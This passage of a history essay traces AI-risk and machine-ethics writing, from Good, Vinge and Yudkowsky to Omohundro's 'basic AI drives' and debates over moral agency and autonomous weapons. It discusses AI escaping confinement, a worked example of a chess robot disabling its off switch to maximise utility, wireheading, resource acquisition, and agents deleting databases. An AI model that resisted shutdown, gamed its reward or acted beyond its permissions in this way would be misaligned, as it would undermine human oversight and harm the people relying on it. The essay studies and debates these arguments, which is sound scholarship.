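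At PARC, Suchman worked even more closely with AI researchers. She wrote *Beyond the Chalkboard* with Mark Stefik, Daniel Bobrow, Foster and other colleagues about the Colab, an experimental meeting room with computers for solving problems together. Stefik and Bobrow were AI researchers, and Stefik was the colleague who had defended Strategic Computing against CPSR's objections. This contact could have drawn Suchman into the study of AI risk only if some of the people around her had been working on it, and those she published with were studying how computers could improve meetings.

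## 1965–2014: How machine ethics and AI risk grew from other roots

A few people elsewhere had been writing about machines that might escape control since before most of the critics began their careers. The statistician I. J. Good, for example, discussed the subject in a lecture at IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). He said that once a machine could design a better machine, people would hand all the problems of science and technology to machines, and the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race. He thought the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

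### From Good to Vinge

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He expected it to contain a vast artificial neural network, quite unlike the rule-based programs that the critics studied twenty years later.

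According to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, Good wrote the paper while he held research posts at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory, and the film director Stanley Kubrick consulted him. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, trace the fear that machines will take control back at least to Alan Turing in 1951, but find only scattered attention to it before the early 2000s. They date the phrase "AI alignment" to around 2016, which makes it newer than all the texts in this history.

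Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, wrote *Technological Singularity* (1993) for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center sponsored with the Ohio Aerospace Institute. Vinge complained that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences of his own idea. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave exact years because an acquaintance had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years.

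The forecast relied on trends in hardware. Vinge reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. Garvey quotes Moravec as saying that AI researchers applying to DARPA in an earlier period were "caught up in a web of increasing exaggeration". That is a reason to be wary of the date, but it doesn't affect Vinge's argument about control, which concerns what would follow if such a machine existed.

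Eric Drexler, who wrote about nanotechnology, had suggested that people could confine superhuman machines and examine their results safely. Vinge doubted this, and asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by keepers who think a million times more slowly. Each hour of the keepers' time would then give the prisoner about 114 years to plan an escape. He also doubted that builders could make a machine safe by giving it rules, because any rules strict enough to work would make it less able than machines without them, and competition would favour the more dangerous machines.

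Vinge's point about rules depends on how firms and armies behave. He claimed that even if every government were terrified, the economic, military and artistic advantages of automation would keep the work going, because humans are naturally competitive. A sociologist would have asked which firms and armies he meant, and under what conditions rivals manage to agree. CPSR's members had spent the previous decade arguing that computer scientists could refuse military funding, so they at least did not think the competition was natural.

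Vinge also thought that networks and better interfaces might make people superhumanly intelligent before AI got there. One of his examples was groupware, which CSCW researchers had been studying since the mid-1980s. He proposed treating a group that used it as "a combination organism". At the time, Suchman was asking who inside such a group gets to label everyone else's messages. Vinge came closer to that kind of question when he warned that amplifying the intelligence of individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", but he did not say who would belong to it.

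### Friendly AI

Transhumanists, who hope to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, discussed such prospects on mailing lists. On 18 April 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky posted *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (Yudkowsky, 2001) to one of them, the Extropians list, offering a draft to "the academic and futurist communities" for comment. The draft had started eight months earlier as a small subpaper and was now 740 kilobytes long. He asked readers to check the list of frequently asked questions before writing to him, because he had already heard many questions about Friendly AI.

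Yudkowsky (2001) published the finished version of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* that June through the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that asked its readers for donations and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). By Friendly AI he meant AI that benefits humans and does not harm them, even after it can make plans in the real world and has improved itself far past the human level. He ruled out any safeguard that depended on the machine being stupid or misinformed, because he expected it to fail in the long run. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain the machine by force, which left only its goals as a way to make it safe.

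Yudkowsky worried, for example, about a "wirehead" AI, which replaces its real goal with whatever indicator is supposed to measure success. He noted that something like this had already happened in Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat in which one part could assign value to itself. Yudkowsky took from Eurisko a warning about how goals go wrong, while Alison Adam asked whose common sense was in Cyc, the project Lenat led later.

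Yudkowsky recognised that people disagree about what counts as friendly. To show how a machine might handle this, he imagined a planet with violent political conflict over which side of the road to drive on. The Dexters want everyone to drive on the right and the Sinisters want everyone on the left, but both ultimately want fewer accidents. A Friendly traffic controller would find out which side has fewer accidents and send cars there. He admitted that he could not think of any interesting real issue that people had argued entirely in these terms.

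That admission matters because accident statistics cannot settle a quarrel between residents who want quiet streets and hauliers who want fast ones. In the dispute over The Coordinator, Suchman had insisted that deciding what counts as good performance is a political act, and choosing between quiet and fast streets is such a decision. Yudkowsky answered that an ideal Friendly AI, before any design compromises, would reason about competing moralities as people do, and would do the right thing even if all its programmers were mistaken about what that was. But people would have no obvious way to tell a machine that had corrected its programmers' morality from one that had abandoned it.

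One passage might have interested a sociologist. Yudkowsky observed that stories about AI are mostly about a clash of wills, and suggested tracing the stories to the social instincts of the people who tell them, and those instincts to evolution. Jansen also explained stories about AI through the people who tell them, but she looked at their interests rather than their instincts. Yudkowsky then made a separate argument about goals.

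Organisations do appear in his chapter on policy. He argued that cheaper computing power makes AI easier to build without making Friendliness any easier, so delay would not help. With enough computing power, a project that skipped the safety work might win, and he guessed that humanity could survive ten leading projects in competition but not a hundred. He treated the projects as differing in speed, funding and how clever their researchers were. He did not ask there who would own them or what their funders would want.

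### Omohundro's argument

In March 2008 Stephen Omohundro, of the Palo Alto company Self-Aware Systems, presented a shorter and more general argument at the first conference on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do many kinds of task. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2008) is the written version, and its bibliographic record places it in a workshop on the "sociocultural, ethical and futurological implications" of AI. At the workshop he followed Ron Arkin, who had spoken about the ethics of military robots and remarked that some listeners might prefer to hear about chess machines. According to the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), Omohundro began by warning that chess robots could be harmful too, and then argued as follows.

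1. An intelligent system has a goal and takes the actions most likely to achieve it. The goal can be anything, and the system may consist of neural networks, rules or something else.
2. A sufficiently powerful system can also change its own software. Better software would help with everything it does afterwards, so it has a strong reason to improve itself. If programmers put up a barrier, the system will treat the barrier as another problem to solve.
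3. A careless change could alter the goal, so the system must first make the goal explicit. If it has several goals, such as playing both chess and checkers, it must also weigh them against each other. It can do this with a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number for how desirable it is.
4. The system will protect its utility function from change, because a future version with different preferences would do badly by the present ones.
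5. It will resist anyone who tries to switch it off. A chess robot that is off plays no chess.
6. It will acquire space, time, energy and matter, because more of these would help with almost any goal. It has no built-in reason to care whom it hurts in the process.

The third step draws on a theorem from economics. An agent that does not behave as if it were maximising some utility function can lose resources for nothing in return. Omohundro's example is someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If he will pay $100 for each move to a city he likes better, after three moves he is back where he started and has $300 less. Omohundro expected a system that could inspect its own design to find and remove such weaknesses before anyone exploited them.

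Invented numbers can illustrate the fifth step. A robot's utility is the number of games it plays. It will play 1,000 games this year if it stays on, but there is a 50% chance that its owner will switch it off tonight. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected total is 500 games. If it disables the switch, which takes as long as playing ten games, its expected total is 990. The robot therefore disables the switch to maximize its utility, without needing any fear, resentment or wish to rule anyone.

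The calculation also includes nothing about the owner except the chance that he will reach for the switch. His position in society makes no difference, so Omohundro's argument needs no account of institutions, but it does need a goal-directed agent. Its first step does not apply to the gentamicin program made of clinicians' rules, because that program does not choose anything by its effect on a goal.

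But the theorem does not restrict what the utility function can be about. A robot whose only goal is to win the current board game can have consistent preferences and still lose nothing if its owner switches it off afterwards. Omohundro's conclusions follow for systems that have long-term objectives and can access their own off switches. Whether anyone builds such systems depends partly on what companies can sell and what their customers will let a machine do without asking. The critics had been studying such questions for years.

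Omohundro said that the drives would be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so he was predicting a default. He also allowed some exceptions, including one suggested to him by Carl Shulman, in which a system might add a taste for retaliation to its utility function and show this to its rivals as a deterrent. He also discussed a chess robot whose utility is the number of wins recorded in an internal register, which it could raise without playing. He thought designers could avoid this by defining utility in terms of what they want to happen in the world. This is sensible advice but hard to follow, because a machine learns about the world only through its own sensors and records.

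In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) recalls that he had expected the argument to prompt audiences to discuss safe designs, but some listeners stood up, red in the face, to object. Mark Waser gave a more considered reply in 2008. He thought that intelligent behaviour tends towards ethics, so highly capable systems would be less of a threat. This is plausible for agents that need each other's cooperation, but less so for one that has become strong enough to do without it.

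Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018) treats Omohundro's paper as a claim about AI "of the kind we already have". Omohundro did include all the systems discussed at the conference, but only once they had become powerful enough. He had not claimed that any chess program of 2008 would resist its owner, so the absence of such resistance does not contradict him.

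According to the same post, Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, mentions the paper in *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought this line of thought to a much larger public. He and Yudkowsky had drawn on each other's work for years. Yudkowsky's 2001 text takes the term "existential risk" from Bostrom, who had put a badly programmed superintelligence fourth on a list of eleven sudden ways humanity might end. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that if making such machines safe is hard enough, people have reason to start work even if the machines are decades away. This answers sceptics who point to the failures of current AI, though it would not persuade those who think no such machine is possible.

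### A planner that can refuse an order

Machine ethics began closer to the critics' field, with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to harm people or let them come to harm. The second requires it to obey orders unless they conflict with the first, and the third requires it to protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the other two. Clarke (1993) examined the laws' implications for information technology in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, a two-part article for the magazine IEEE Computer. A few months later two computer scientists at the University of Washington tried to build part of the first law into a planning program.

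*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) begins with two accidents. In one, a robot fills a pothole on request but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway. In the other, a "softbot", or software robot, told to bring disk use below 90 per cent, does so by deleting irreplaceable files. Both machines achieved their goals, but Weld and Etzioni wanted a planner that would notice the damage a plan would do before acting on it.

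They added two kinds of condition to the goal. Suppose a plan takes the world from its first state, *W*<sub>0</sub>, through a series of actions to its last, *W*<sub>n</sub>. The plan satisfies dont-disturb(*C*) if everything for which *C* is true in *W*<sub>0</sub> still has *C* true after every action. It satisfies restore(*C*) if *C* is true again in *W*<sub>n</sub>, unless the goal requires otherwise. A restore condition therefore lets the planner make *C* false along the way, as long as it later makes *C* true again.

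For the softbot, a suitable dont-disturb condition is that each file is either on tape or still on the disk. The planner considers deleting a paper to free some space, and checks the effects of deletion against the condition. If the paper is not on tape, there is a conflict, and the planner has four ways of dealing with one:

- It can ignore the conflict if the effect was already true at the start. This does not help here, because the paper still exists.
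- Some actions cause damage only in certain circumstances, and the planner can make sure that those circumstances do not arise. Deletion always deletes.
- It can add a step that makes the effect harmless, in this case copying the paper to tape first.
- It can drop the action and look for another way to free space.

If every way of reaching the goal breaks a dont-disturb condition, the planner refuses the command. Restore conditions are weaker. A softbot that has to uncompress some old mail to search it should compress the files again afterwards, but if it cannot, it still does the search and leaves the files uncompressed. The planner therefore puts safety first, then the user's command, then tidiness.

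The dont-disturb conditions compare each state with the state the agent found the world in. If one of a user's private files is already open to everybody, the agent doesn't have to restrict it, but must not open others to everybody. Doing nothing therefore satisfies every condition, so people can add as many as they like without giving the planner a contradictory set.

Weld and Etzioni considered but rejected a utility function, because a planner looking for the best plan may have to examine every possible plan. Their planner accepts the first plan it finds that reaches the goal and meets the conditions. It has less reason than Omohundro's chess robot to gather resources or guard its off switch, since it stops searching once it finds a good enough plan. But that plan could still cause harm that the conditions don't cover.

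The scheme also assumes, as classical planning does, that the agent knows everything relevant about the world at the start, that nothing changes unless the agent changes it, and that every action has exactly the effects its description lists. Suchman had attacked this picture of action seven years earlier. Weld and Etzioni knew how restrictive these assumptions were, and ended by listing how to weaken them as their most important open question.

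They even discussed "situated action researchers", a phrase that recalls the title of Suchman's *Plans and Situated Actions*. They meant AI researchers who built programs that react to their surroundings instead of planning. They supposed these researchers would make an agent safe by carefully engineering its interactions with its environment. They replied that somebody would have to repeat this engineering for every goal and, if users had different notions of harm, for every user.

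It is a reasonable objection, but it applies to their own planner too, because someone has to write the conditions. If everybody in an office knows not to touch the folder marked "old" on the shared disk, nobody may think to tell the softbot. Forsythe had found that knowledge engineers regularly left out this kind of knowledge. People who share a disk may also disagree about which files are worth keeping, and a user who can add dont-disturb conditions can veto everyone else's orders. Suchman and Winograd were arguing in print that same year about who should choose the categories that govern other people's work, and their argument would have been useful here.

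Asimov's law also forbids harm through inaction, which Weld and Etzioni mostly set aside. A softbot could apply its conditions to users' actions too, much as programs already ask whether people really want to delete all their files. Weld and Etzioni guessed that users would find this extremely annoying. An agent without complete information might also neglect its work and spend all its time looking for accidents to prevent.

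Philosophers also took up the subject. Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser published "Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent" in 2000. The AAAI, where McDermott had warned of an AI winter, held a symposium on machine ethics in 2005, and Wendell Wallach and Allen published the book *Moral Machines* in 2009. Weld and Etzioni had asked how a program could avoid damage. An artificial moral agent would have to do more than avoid damage, and philosophers and STS scholars later disputed whether any machine could be one. Researchers were still interested in the older engineering question in 2009, when a volume on safety in multi-agent systems reprinted Weld and Etzioni's paper.

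### Patrons, readers and references

Machine ethics began with the same kinds of funders as the rest of American AI. Weld and Etzioni thanked their university, the National Science Foundation and the Office of Naval Research for supporting their work on a program designed to refuse orders. They wrote for other planning researchers and used only methods that those researchers could add to existing planners.

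AI risk had less to do with DARPA, and its writers knew each other. *Creating Friendly AI* opens with praise from Drexler, whose work Vinge had discussed, and from Ben Goertzel, an AI entrepreneur. Goertzel later helped edit the proceedings in which *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) was due to appear. Robin Hanson, an economist and research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, debated the intelligence explosion with Yudkowsky. MIRI published their exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). After *Superintelligence* appeared, Elon Musk gave $10 million for research on keeping AI safe, including $1.5 million intended for a centre that Bostrom would lead.

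A writer who depends on donors and a mailing list has no referees to point out literature he has missed, and nobody to object that a machine that does not yet exist is no subject for research. Kling could barely defend a course on computers and society to his colleagues, and it is hard to see how anyone in his department could have spent eight months on Friendly AI. Freedom from academic oversight probably explains both why the work got done and why the people doing it read so little social science.

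The references offer limited support for this. Yudkowsky's 2001 list has 20 works, six of them fiction. The others include works on evolutionary psychology and nanotechnology, and a Los Alamos report on whether a nuclear bomb could set fire to the atmosphere, but nothing by the STS critics. Vinge doesn't name them either, though he cites two other critics of AI, the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle, and concedes that the Singularity might never come if either is right. He had a reason to answer people who said that machines could not think, but Suchman and Forsythe had not claimed this, and he could have accepted most of what they wrote without changing his forecast.

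Weld and Etzioni cite almost nothing except work on planning and representation. They cite David Chapman, who had built a reactive program with Agre, but only for his earlier work on planning. They also cite Nancy Leveson's 1986 survey of software safety, the field in which arguments like Parnas's had lasted best. They ask how agent safety relates to software safety in general, and leave the question open.

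These lists are too short to prove much. The bibliographies of *Moral Machines*, *Superintelligence* and Suchman's *Human-Machine Reconfigurations* (2007) would be a better test, but they have not been checked.

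## 1992–2017: The few direct arguments between the two sides

A few writers did read the other side's work. Between 1992 and 2017, several philosophers and computer ethicists, and one of the original critics, argued about whether a computer can be a moral agent. They mostly wanted to know who is to blame when a program does harm. Only the last of these arguments, in 2017, dealt at any length with the fear that people might lose control of a machine.

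In "Human Agency and Responsible Computing" (1992), written for software designers, Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn argued that computers cannot be moral agents because they have no intentions. (Smith had been more cautious in 1985, when he declined to call it impossible to build morality into computers.) Friedman and Kahn concluded that designers should not make programs look like agents either, because users may then hold the program responsible for what people have done with it. If a bank's program prints "I have decided to refuse your loan", the customer has nobody to argue with, although a manager chose the lending rule. This is good advice even if the philosophical claim is wrong, because the manager would still be responsible even if the machine deserved some of the blame.

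### Moral agents without minds

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, both at Oxford, dropped the requirement that a moral agent have intentions. They proposed a "mind-less morality", in which something can do good or evil without free will, mental states or responsibility. They wanted the idea to cover animals and organisations as well as software.

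They define an agent as something interactive, autonomous and adaptable. It is interactive if it responds to a stimulus by changing its state, autonomous if it can also change its state without a stimulus, and adaptable if it can change the rules by which its state changes. Whether something meets these conditions depends on the level of abstraction, which is the set of features an observer chooses to consider.

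Suppose the hospital's dosing program now adjusts its own rules every night, using the day's blood readings. A nurse sees only weights, readings and recommended doses. At her level, the program is an agent because it responds to a new weight, changes its recommendations overnight without anyone touching it, and treats the same patient differently in June than in May. A programmer reading the code sees a clock that starts a fixed procedure at midnight. At his level, the program is neither autonomous nor adaptable, so it is not an agent. Floridi and Sanders do not regard either description as the true one.

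They treat morality as a threshold on the features observed at the chosen level. An agent is good if all its actions stay within the threshold, and evil if any action violates it. The program recommended 770 milligrams for a 70-kilogram man, which is 11 milligrams per kilogram. If the hospital sets a limit of 7 milligrams per kilogram, the program counts as evil. But the clerk had recorded the man's weight as 154 kilograms, so an observer who sees only the record gets 5 milligrams per kilogram and finds the program good. A person has to decide which weight to use, and the verdict depends on that decision.

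The definition still has a practical use, because it lets the hospital call the program's behaviour bad, and repair or remove it, without first settling whether the program has a mind. Floridi and Sanders accept what they call the "cost", which is that some software now counts as a moral agent. Stahl had already discussed an earlier version of their claim. Floridi and Sanders's 2004 reference list includes the films *WarGames* and *Blade Runner* but none of the nine critics.

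### Johnson brings the designers back

Deborah Johnson (2006), a computer ethicist in the University of Virginia's Department of Science, Technology, and Society, thought the drawbacks were too great in *Computer systems*. She used work from science studies on how artifacts depend on the people and institutions around them, though she was not one of the original critics.

Johnson begins with a standard philosophical account of action, in which an agent must have mental states, including an intention to act. It must also act outwardly, its internal states must cause the act, and the result must affect someone who can be helped or harmed. She grants that computers can meet every condition except the one about mental states. Even if a computer's internal states counted as mental, she says, the computer would lack an intention to act, because such an intention comes from freedom. In her example,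 John and Jack have identical beliefs and desires about Mary, but John shoots her and Jack does not, because only John forms the intention.

Johnson admits that this freedom is "somewhat mysterious". Some philosophers had suggested that neural networks, whose behaviour can surprise their programmers, might have something similar. She answers that nobody has any way of knowing whether the two are alike in the morally relevant respect. That is a reason to suspend judgement, but she concludes that computers can never be independent moral agents. Her argument also has little force against Floridi and Sanders, who had deliberately dropped the requirement of mental states.

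Her STS argument addresses Floridi and Sanders's position more directly. She argues that people can think of a computer as a separate thing only by mentally removing everyone who designed it, installed it and uses it. Floridi and Sanders allow any level of abstraction that suits the observer's purpose, but Johnson replies that a level that leaves out the designers, installers and users is irrelevant to moral agency. She would reject both the nurse's and the programmer's descriptions of the dosing program, since neither includes the manager who bought it.

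Johnson's simplest case is a landmine that kills a child many years after a battle. Nobody meant to kill that child, but a designer made the mine to explode under enough weight and soldiers placed it in that field. Johnson holds that the designer, the user and the artifact act together. She says the same of a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, plants a worm in them and learns which methods work best. Its designer and user may eventually not know how it gets in, but in her view this "makes no difference" to who acted and means that they took a risk with consequences they could not foresee.

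Johnson thinks computers are "moral entities" and not morally neutral, because their design affects what people can do to each other. She objects to calling them "moral agents" because she thinks the label encourages people to believe that technology develops by its own logic, and so discourages them from intervening. Someone could test this prediction by giving two groups of readers the same accident report, calling the program a moral agent in only one version, and asking what its maker should do, but Johnson offers no evidence of that kind.

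In *Un-making artificial moral agents*, Johnson and Miller (2008) addressed Floridi and Sanders by name. They called the pair's 2004 article "seminal" but objected to treating computer systems apart from their designers and from the social conditions in which people make and use them. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses Floridi and Sanders's own levels of abstraction to distinguish computers from human moral agents. It also concludes that designers remain responsible for a program even if it rewrites itself.

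The two sides were closer on this last question than their vocabulary suggests. Because Floridi and Sanders separate morality from responsibility, they can call a program evil and still hold its manufacturer responsible. In *Faultless responsibility*, Floridi later considered how to allocate responsibility for harm that arises from a network of people, programs and mixed teams. Johnson's trio of designer, artifact and user would be a small network of this kind.

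### Alison Adam defends Floridi

Adam (2008), one of the original critics, defended Floridi's wider theory, information ethics, in *Ethics for things*, which appeared in the same double issue of *Ethics and Information Technology* as Johnson and Miller's attack. Information ethics includes non-human things on an equal basis in moral thinking, and several philosophers had objected to this. Adam defended it using actor-network theory, Daniel Dennett's idea that people can treat a thing "as if" it had intentions, and Lorenzo Magnani's account of objects as "moral mediators".

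She had come close to this position in *Delegating and Distributing Morality*, an article on privacy that draws on Floridi, Sanders, Collins and Latour. There she argued that behaviour can be morally meaningful without intentions, and that treating a database of personal data as a moral agent is not necessarily a problem. She added that people must balance what they delegate to such a database against what they keep for themselves. For example, a clinic that has promised to delete old addresses might have its database do so automatically, because busy staff would forget. Somebody would still have to answer a former patient who needed the record.

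Adam and Johnson used the same body of STS work to support opposing positions. Adam's position was close to actor-network theory, which already counted things as actors whether or not they had minds. Readers of *Artificial Knowing* might still have expected her to side with Johnson, since in 1998 she had asked whose knowledge a program contains. *Angels and artifacts* similarly links Floridi and Sanders's proposal to the STS debate over speed bumps, which slow down drivers who have no wish to be careful. Johnson also used Latour, in 2017, but to point out that designers always divide tasks between people and machines.

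Neither position required thinking about machines with goals. If someone disables the clinic's deletion routine, the database will not look for another way to protect the patients. Adam could therefore accept the database as a moral agent without coming closer to the study of AI risk. Brey (2014) preferred to call such artifacts "moral factors", though he allowed that some future robots might be capable of moral deliberation and so resemble human moral agents.

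### Sociotechnical blindness

The argument finally included a machine with a goal, Omohundro's chess robot. In *Reframing AI Discourse*, Johnson and Verdicchio (2017) criticized a later version of it, along with a machine imagined by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. That machine is instructed to make all people happy, and its options include killing everyone, lobotomizing them, or surgically fixing permanent smiles on their faces.

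Johnson and Verdicchio accused both writers of sociotechnical blindness, which they define as "blindness to all of the human actors involved and all of the decisions necessary" to make AI systems. They also thought the word "autonomy" misled the public. Engineers use it for a machine that works out what to do as it runs, based on the conditions it meets and without human intervention, but other people take it to mean that the machine has free will and interests of its own.

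They then dispute the chess robot example itself. They argue that the robot's goal must ultimately come from a human designer, even if another machine built it. It cannot shoot anyone unless it has an arm and its software contains a command for moving that arm, which either a programmer wrote or the machine learned. To imagine otherwise, they write, is "nothing short of magic". They compare the robot to a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner whose owner cannot predict its path across the floor but can be sure that it will not fly. Similarly, Microsoft's Twitter bot learned racial slurs from users but did not learn to get into anyone's bank account.

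The philosopher Andreas Matthias had described a harder case in 2004, the "responsibility gap", in which a learning machine does harm that nobody could have foreseen. In his example, a robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery, and runs into a child. Johnson and Verdicchio answered that designers who gave it the ability to gallop should also have given it the goal of avoiding obstacles. They concluded that people have reason to fear the decisions of the humans in AI systems, so they thought a 2015 open letter against autonomous weapons made much more sense than warnings about uncontrollable AI. Gary Chapman had a similar preference in 1987.

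The charge does identify a gap in Omohundro's argument. His chess robot disables its off switch, breaks into computers and robs banks, but he says little about who connected it to the switch, the computers or the banks. A company could refuse to make any of these connections, or a government could forbid them.

### Can people lose control of what they made?

Naming the humans behind a system helps to settle who should answer for it and shows where someone could have intervened before its release, but those humans may no longer be able to stop it. The landmine in Johnson's own example would still explode even if historians identified the factory, the army and the officer who ordered the minefield.

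The argument from hardware also weakens as machines become more general. A Roomba has wheels and a brush, so its owner can rule out most disasters by looking at it. A program that types commands on a networked computer can produce nearly 10<sup>43</sup> different 30-character commands using only 26 letters and a space. The program stays within the keyboard its designers specified, as Johnson and Verdicchio say, but the designers can know this boundary and still be almost unable to predict the next command. An AIhub article on accountability describes AI agents that already work in live infrastructure, where they have deleted databases.

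Someone reading the software might not recognise the harmful command. The second dosing program, for example, could avoid the pharmacist's checks without any rule that mentioned them. Saying that the designers should have added another goal does not help much either. Once they have thought of the child, they can add the goal of avoiding obstacles, but they also have to think of everything else that a galloping robot might hit, spill or frighten. Weld and Etzioni had the same difficulty with their lists of things a softbot must not disturb.

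Johnson and Verdicchio themselves explain that people watch an autonomous machine less closely and so find it harder to predict. This is one way designers and users could lose control while remaining fully responsible. Johnson's worm program illustrates another, since the people who launched it no longer know how it works.

Johnson and Verdicchio also relied on doubts about what machines could do. They wrote that the hypothetical machines were impossible with the computing of 2017 "and for the foreseeable future", although elsewhere in the article they called the new forms of computing that such machines would need neither probable nor improbable, "but simply unknown". Johnson's earlier argument with Floridi was mainly about what should be judged, but by 2017 she was also disputing what a particular machine could do. The explanation that the two sides merely studied different things therefore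 fits the earlier exchanges better than this one.

### A debate in two journals

Most of these articles appeared in *Minds and Machines* or *Ethics and Information Technology*. Both journals regularly covered moral agency, and an author answering an article had good reason to publish where its readers would see the reply. Few outsiders joined in, although Floridi and Sanders's article was well known, with 716 citations in the Scopus database. Machine ethicists had access to the opposing case, since Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson reprinted Johnson's *Computer Systems* in their 2011 anthology on machine ethics.

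The debate was less useful to other researchers. Ethnographers could not study a disagreement about the definition of an agent by observing a workplace. Researchers on AI risk did not need to settle the question, because Omohundro's calculation gives the same result whether or not philosophers call the robot a moral agent. An engineer who fully agreed with Johnson's reply would accept responsibility for the robot but would still have to work out how to build an off switch that the robot had no reason to disable.

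## 2009–2026: What the original critics later said about autonomous weapons and AI risk

Johnson and Verdicchio had more sympathy for a campaign against autonomous weapons than for warnings about uncontrollable AI. Lucy Suchman had already joined that campaign. In 2013 she and the roboticist Noel Sharkey published an article on "autonomous killing machines", and by 2016 she was a member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), founded in 2009. *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* (Sauer 2016) describes ICRAC as a small network of experts on AI, robotics and arms control. Sauer, himself a member, explains that the campaign was about weapons that, once activated, find and attack targets without further human intervention. In 2016 only forerunners of these weapons existed, such as guns on Navy ships that automatically shoot at incoming missiles.

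ICRAC started from a moral position. According to ICRAC's *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, the founding mission statement only proposed considering whether "machines should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people". In its later Berlin Statement, ICRAC called it unacceptable for machines to decide on the use of violence, and demanded that at least one human being answer for every such decision. The members "declared a new principle" without claiming that law, philosophy or science could prove them right.

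Suchman argued differently on 12 April 2016, when she gave evidence in Geneva to a meeting of experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This United Nations treaty, which had 123 member states, had already banned blinding lasers before any army used them. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2016 CCW meeting of experts on autonomous weapons* (2016) lists her under Lancaster University and the Society for Social Studies of Science. ICRAC made its own statement the same day, so she was speaking for her discipline rather than for ICRAC. She talked about what it takes to follow a rule, which had been her subject since she studied office clerks in the early 1980s.

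### Can anyone program a weapon to recognise a civilian?

International humanitarian law limits how people may fight wars. Its principle of distinction forbids attacks on civilians and on soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Suchman (2016), in *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*, argued that nobody can turn this principle into a program.

She began with the example of a soldier ordered to attack only combatants. The order does not tell him which of the people in front of him are combatants. Whoever gives it assumes that he can work that out from the situation around him, an ability that armies call situational awareness. A machine, she argued, can act on a rule only if its designers have specified the conditions for each action unambiguously. For the principle of distinction, they would need a definition of a civilian that an algorithm could use, and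 the law does not supply one. The 1949 Geneva Convention appeals to "common sense", and a 1977 protocol essentially defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant.

Suppose a weapon's camera picks out a man with a rifle beside a road. He may be a fighter, a farmer guarding his sheep, or a fighter on his way to surrender. The instruction "Attack him unless he is a civilian" gives the program no visible feature to detect. "Attack adults who carry rifles" does, but it is a different rule and would have the weapon kill the farmer. Suchman pointed out that heat sensors can find a human being but cannot tell what kind of person it is, and that many fighters no longer wear uniforms. Face recognition works only on people who are already in a database. For anyone else, the weapon would have to rely on a profile of how fighters tend to behave. Suchman considered such profiles stereotypes, and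 American forces had used them to choose drone targets in "signature strikes".

She also borrowed Parnas's argument about missile defence, that no simulation can show how software will cope with a real enemy.

An obvious objection is that modern programs learn from examples, so they can recognise dogs even though nobody can define a dog in terms a computer could check. Suchman replied in a footnote that learning algorithms still depend on data in specified formats. That reply is insufficient, because a program can learn distinctions that its designers could not have written down. A stronger reply would have been that someone has to label the training pictures, and what makes the farmer a civilian is mostly what he has been doing for the past month. If the pictures don't contain that information, a program can't learn it from more of them.

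Suchman said her argument rested on evidence, not principle. Her evidence was that by 2016 nobody had made progress on giving machines situational awareness in an unpredictable setting. Yet she concluded that this was "at best an unsolved problem" and, in her own view, an unsolvable one. The lack of progress supports only the first conclusion, and the second is the kind of claim that had gone badly for other critics.

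Suchman quoted a Pentagon planning document that described the special feature of an autonomous system as "its ability to be goal-directed in unpredictable situations". The Pentagon was asking for almost exactly the kind of machine Omohundro had warned about. She argued that it could not have one, because nobody could translate "laws and strategies" into code. She did not discuss what such a weapon might do if somebody built it, for instance whether it would obey an order to return before finishing its mission.

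### Better than a frightened soldier

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin is the best-known defender of the opposite view, that machines may one day respect the laws of war better than soldiers do. As Sauer, who favours a ban, summarises the case, machines feel neither fear nor stress and do not overreact. They also have no instinct of self-preservation, so a robot could wait for certainty before firing, while a soldier who waits may be killed.

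A machine can tell fighters from civilians better than a soldier can and still not meet Suchman's objection, as an invented example shows. A town contains 980 civilians and 20 fighters out of uniform. A tired soldier classifies 90 per cent of each group correctly, so he identifies 18 fighters and 98 civilians as fighters. A machine that classifies 95 per cent of each group correctly identifies 19 fighters and 49 civilians as fighters. The machine halves the number of civilians in danger, but 72 per cent of the people it picks out are still civilians, and nobody would accept an order to shoot them all. Arkin's side compares the machine with the soldier, whereas Suchman compares it with what the law requires. The percentages also leave out other things the soldier can do, such as shout a question or wait for someone who knows the town.

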